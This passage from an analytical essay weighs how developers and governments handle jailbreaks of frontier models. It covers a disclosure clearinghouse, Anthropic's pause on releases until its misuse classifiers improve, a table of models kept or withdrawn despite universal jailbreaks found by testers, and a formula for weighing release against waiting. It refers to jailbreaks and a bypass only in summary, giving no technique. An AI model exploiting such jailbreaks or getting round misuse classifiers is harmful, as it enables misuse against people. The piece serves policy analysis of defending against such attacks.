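Reproducing an attack, developing variants and testing them across the industry could also easily take longer than the day between Amazon's call and the shutdown. CNAS does not say whether a model should stay available during that time. Withdrawing it by default would let any alarming phone call, including one from a competitor, take a product offline, while leaving it up would give attackers extra days to use a jailbreak that might turn out to be severe.

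Researchers might also worry that the NSA would keep a useful jailbreak for itself, since it breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones. Government control over disclosure would leave outside researchers less free to publish than the independent clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want.

Some later steps cover parts of the plan. Anthropic has promised prompt notice and safeguards for independent testing. These commitments resemble central intake, but they bind only one company. Anthropic also agreed to take part in a federal clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities that an executive order of 2 June had set up, though a software flaw differs from a jailbreak. The Frontier Model Forum's proposed severity scale could supply the ratings.

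The administration has leaned towards controlling models before release. In June, an official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration first, and another person called the result a "de-facto licensing regime". Amodei now also wants earlier decisions, and has suggested that a new law could let a federal AI centre determine when developers should pause (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

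### Anthropic's own pause

On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He said the classifiers did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require.

The release pause is separate from another decision in the same essay, to delay training Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the training delay was meant to secure the model against theft and improve its alignment. Amodei gave a January review date for the training delay but no end date for the release pause.

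He also did not name a jailbreak, a failed test or a required score. Anthropic may have good reasons not to describe weaknesses it hasn't fixed yet, but outsiders cannot tell whether the standard is strict or when Anthropic has met it. A published threshold, such as a minimum number of hours of expert testing without a universal jailbreak being found, would make the pause easier for outsiders to check and for other companies to copy.

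The table compares this decision with four earlier ones. The GPT-5.5 result comes from CNAS.

| Model | Known weakness | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | The UK Institute found a universal jailbreak within six hours in April | OpenAI kept the model available |
| Claude Fable 5 | The Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak | Anthropic released the model, then withdrew it under the order |
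| GPT-5.6 | The Institute expected more universal cyber jailbreaks like those it had reported | OpenAI released the model |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's search for new techniques had found more jailbreaks | OpenAI released the model while still testing the mitigations |
| Anthropic's next models | Anthropic judged its misuse classifiers too weak | Anthropic held the models back |

The existence of a jailbreak doesn't by itself determine whether a model is released or delayed. GPT-5.5 stayed available despite having a universal jailbreak, while Fable 5 went offline without a known one. Model capability explains some of the difference. The official who spoke to Axios said the administration was not worried about other models because they were less capable than Mythos. But OpenAI released Astra after giving it the highest cyber rating in its own framework, so developers evidently also differ on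 how good safeguards must be.

### Release or wait?

Suppose a developer will finish improving its filters in d days whether or not it releases the model now. Let b be the daily benefit of general access, r the expected number of serious misuses per day through jailbreaks, and g the extra harm each one does compared with what the attacker could have done using other tools. The net gain from waiting is

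d · (r · g − b)

so waiting is worthwhile only if r · g is greater than b. With made-up numbers, a model with b = 10, r = 0.1 and g = 50 should go out, because the expected harm of 5 a day is less than the benefit. If its successor has b = 20 and g = 300, the same filters are no longer good enough, since the expected harm is now 30 a day. Filters that halved r would bring it down to 15 and justify release. This is roughly Amodei's argument. Classifiers that were adequate for one model can be inadequate for the next without getting any worse.

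In June, Anthropic defended Fable 5 by arguing, in effect, that g was close to zero for Amazon's bypass because attackers could get the same help from other models. That argument weakens as a model becomes more capable than its competitors. Anthropic's pause also achieves less if a competitor releases an equally capable model with worse filters, because attackers can use that one instead.

The case for release also depends heavily on b, and defenders account for much of b. Moussouris told Axios that every AI model needs to help defenders as Fable 5 did, or defence won't keep up with attackers. Experts quoted in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) feared that developers might remove models' ability to find flaws if they expect to be punished for it. The shutdown also affected many users outside security teams. British MP Tom Tugendhat said dozens of British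 hospitals and companies lost access overnight.

A pause harms defenders less if they can get the model another way. Fable 5's safeguards already kept its strongest cyber abilities from ordinary users, so the open letter's complaint about losing the best models applies most strongly to Mythos 5. A developer can hold back the public version and still supply vetted defenders. Five days before Fable 5 came back, the government restored some organisations' access to Mythos 5.

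The formula leaves out the possibility that waiting slows repairs, because developers learn from live traffic about attacks that their own testers missed. This is one reason Anthropic keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days. The formula also leaves out a reason to wait, which is that withdrawing a hosted model does not take back an exploit or a weapon recipe that somebody has already obtained. For catastrophic misuse, r is tiny and g is enormous, and nobody can estimate their product well. A developer that waits because of this uncertainty needs some idea of what evidence would be enough to release the model, since further testing can lower r but will never show that it is zero.

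Commercial pressure usually favours release. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the November announcement, so investors did not obviously punish it for slowing down, but the announcement covered much more than the release pause, and one day's trading is weak evidence of what a long pause would cost. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees from model-building teams to safety and security work. Nolan reports that these are in addition to dozens it had already moved. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on the model's cyber safeguards and then released it on schedule.
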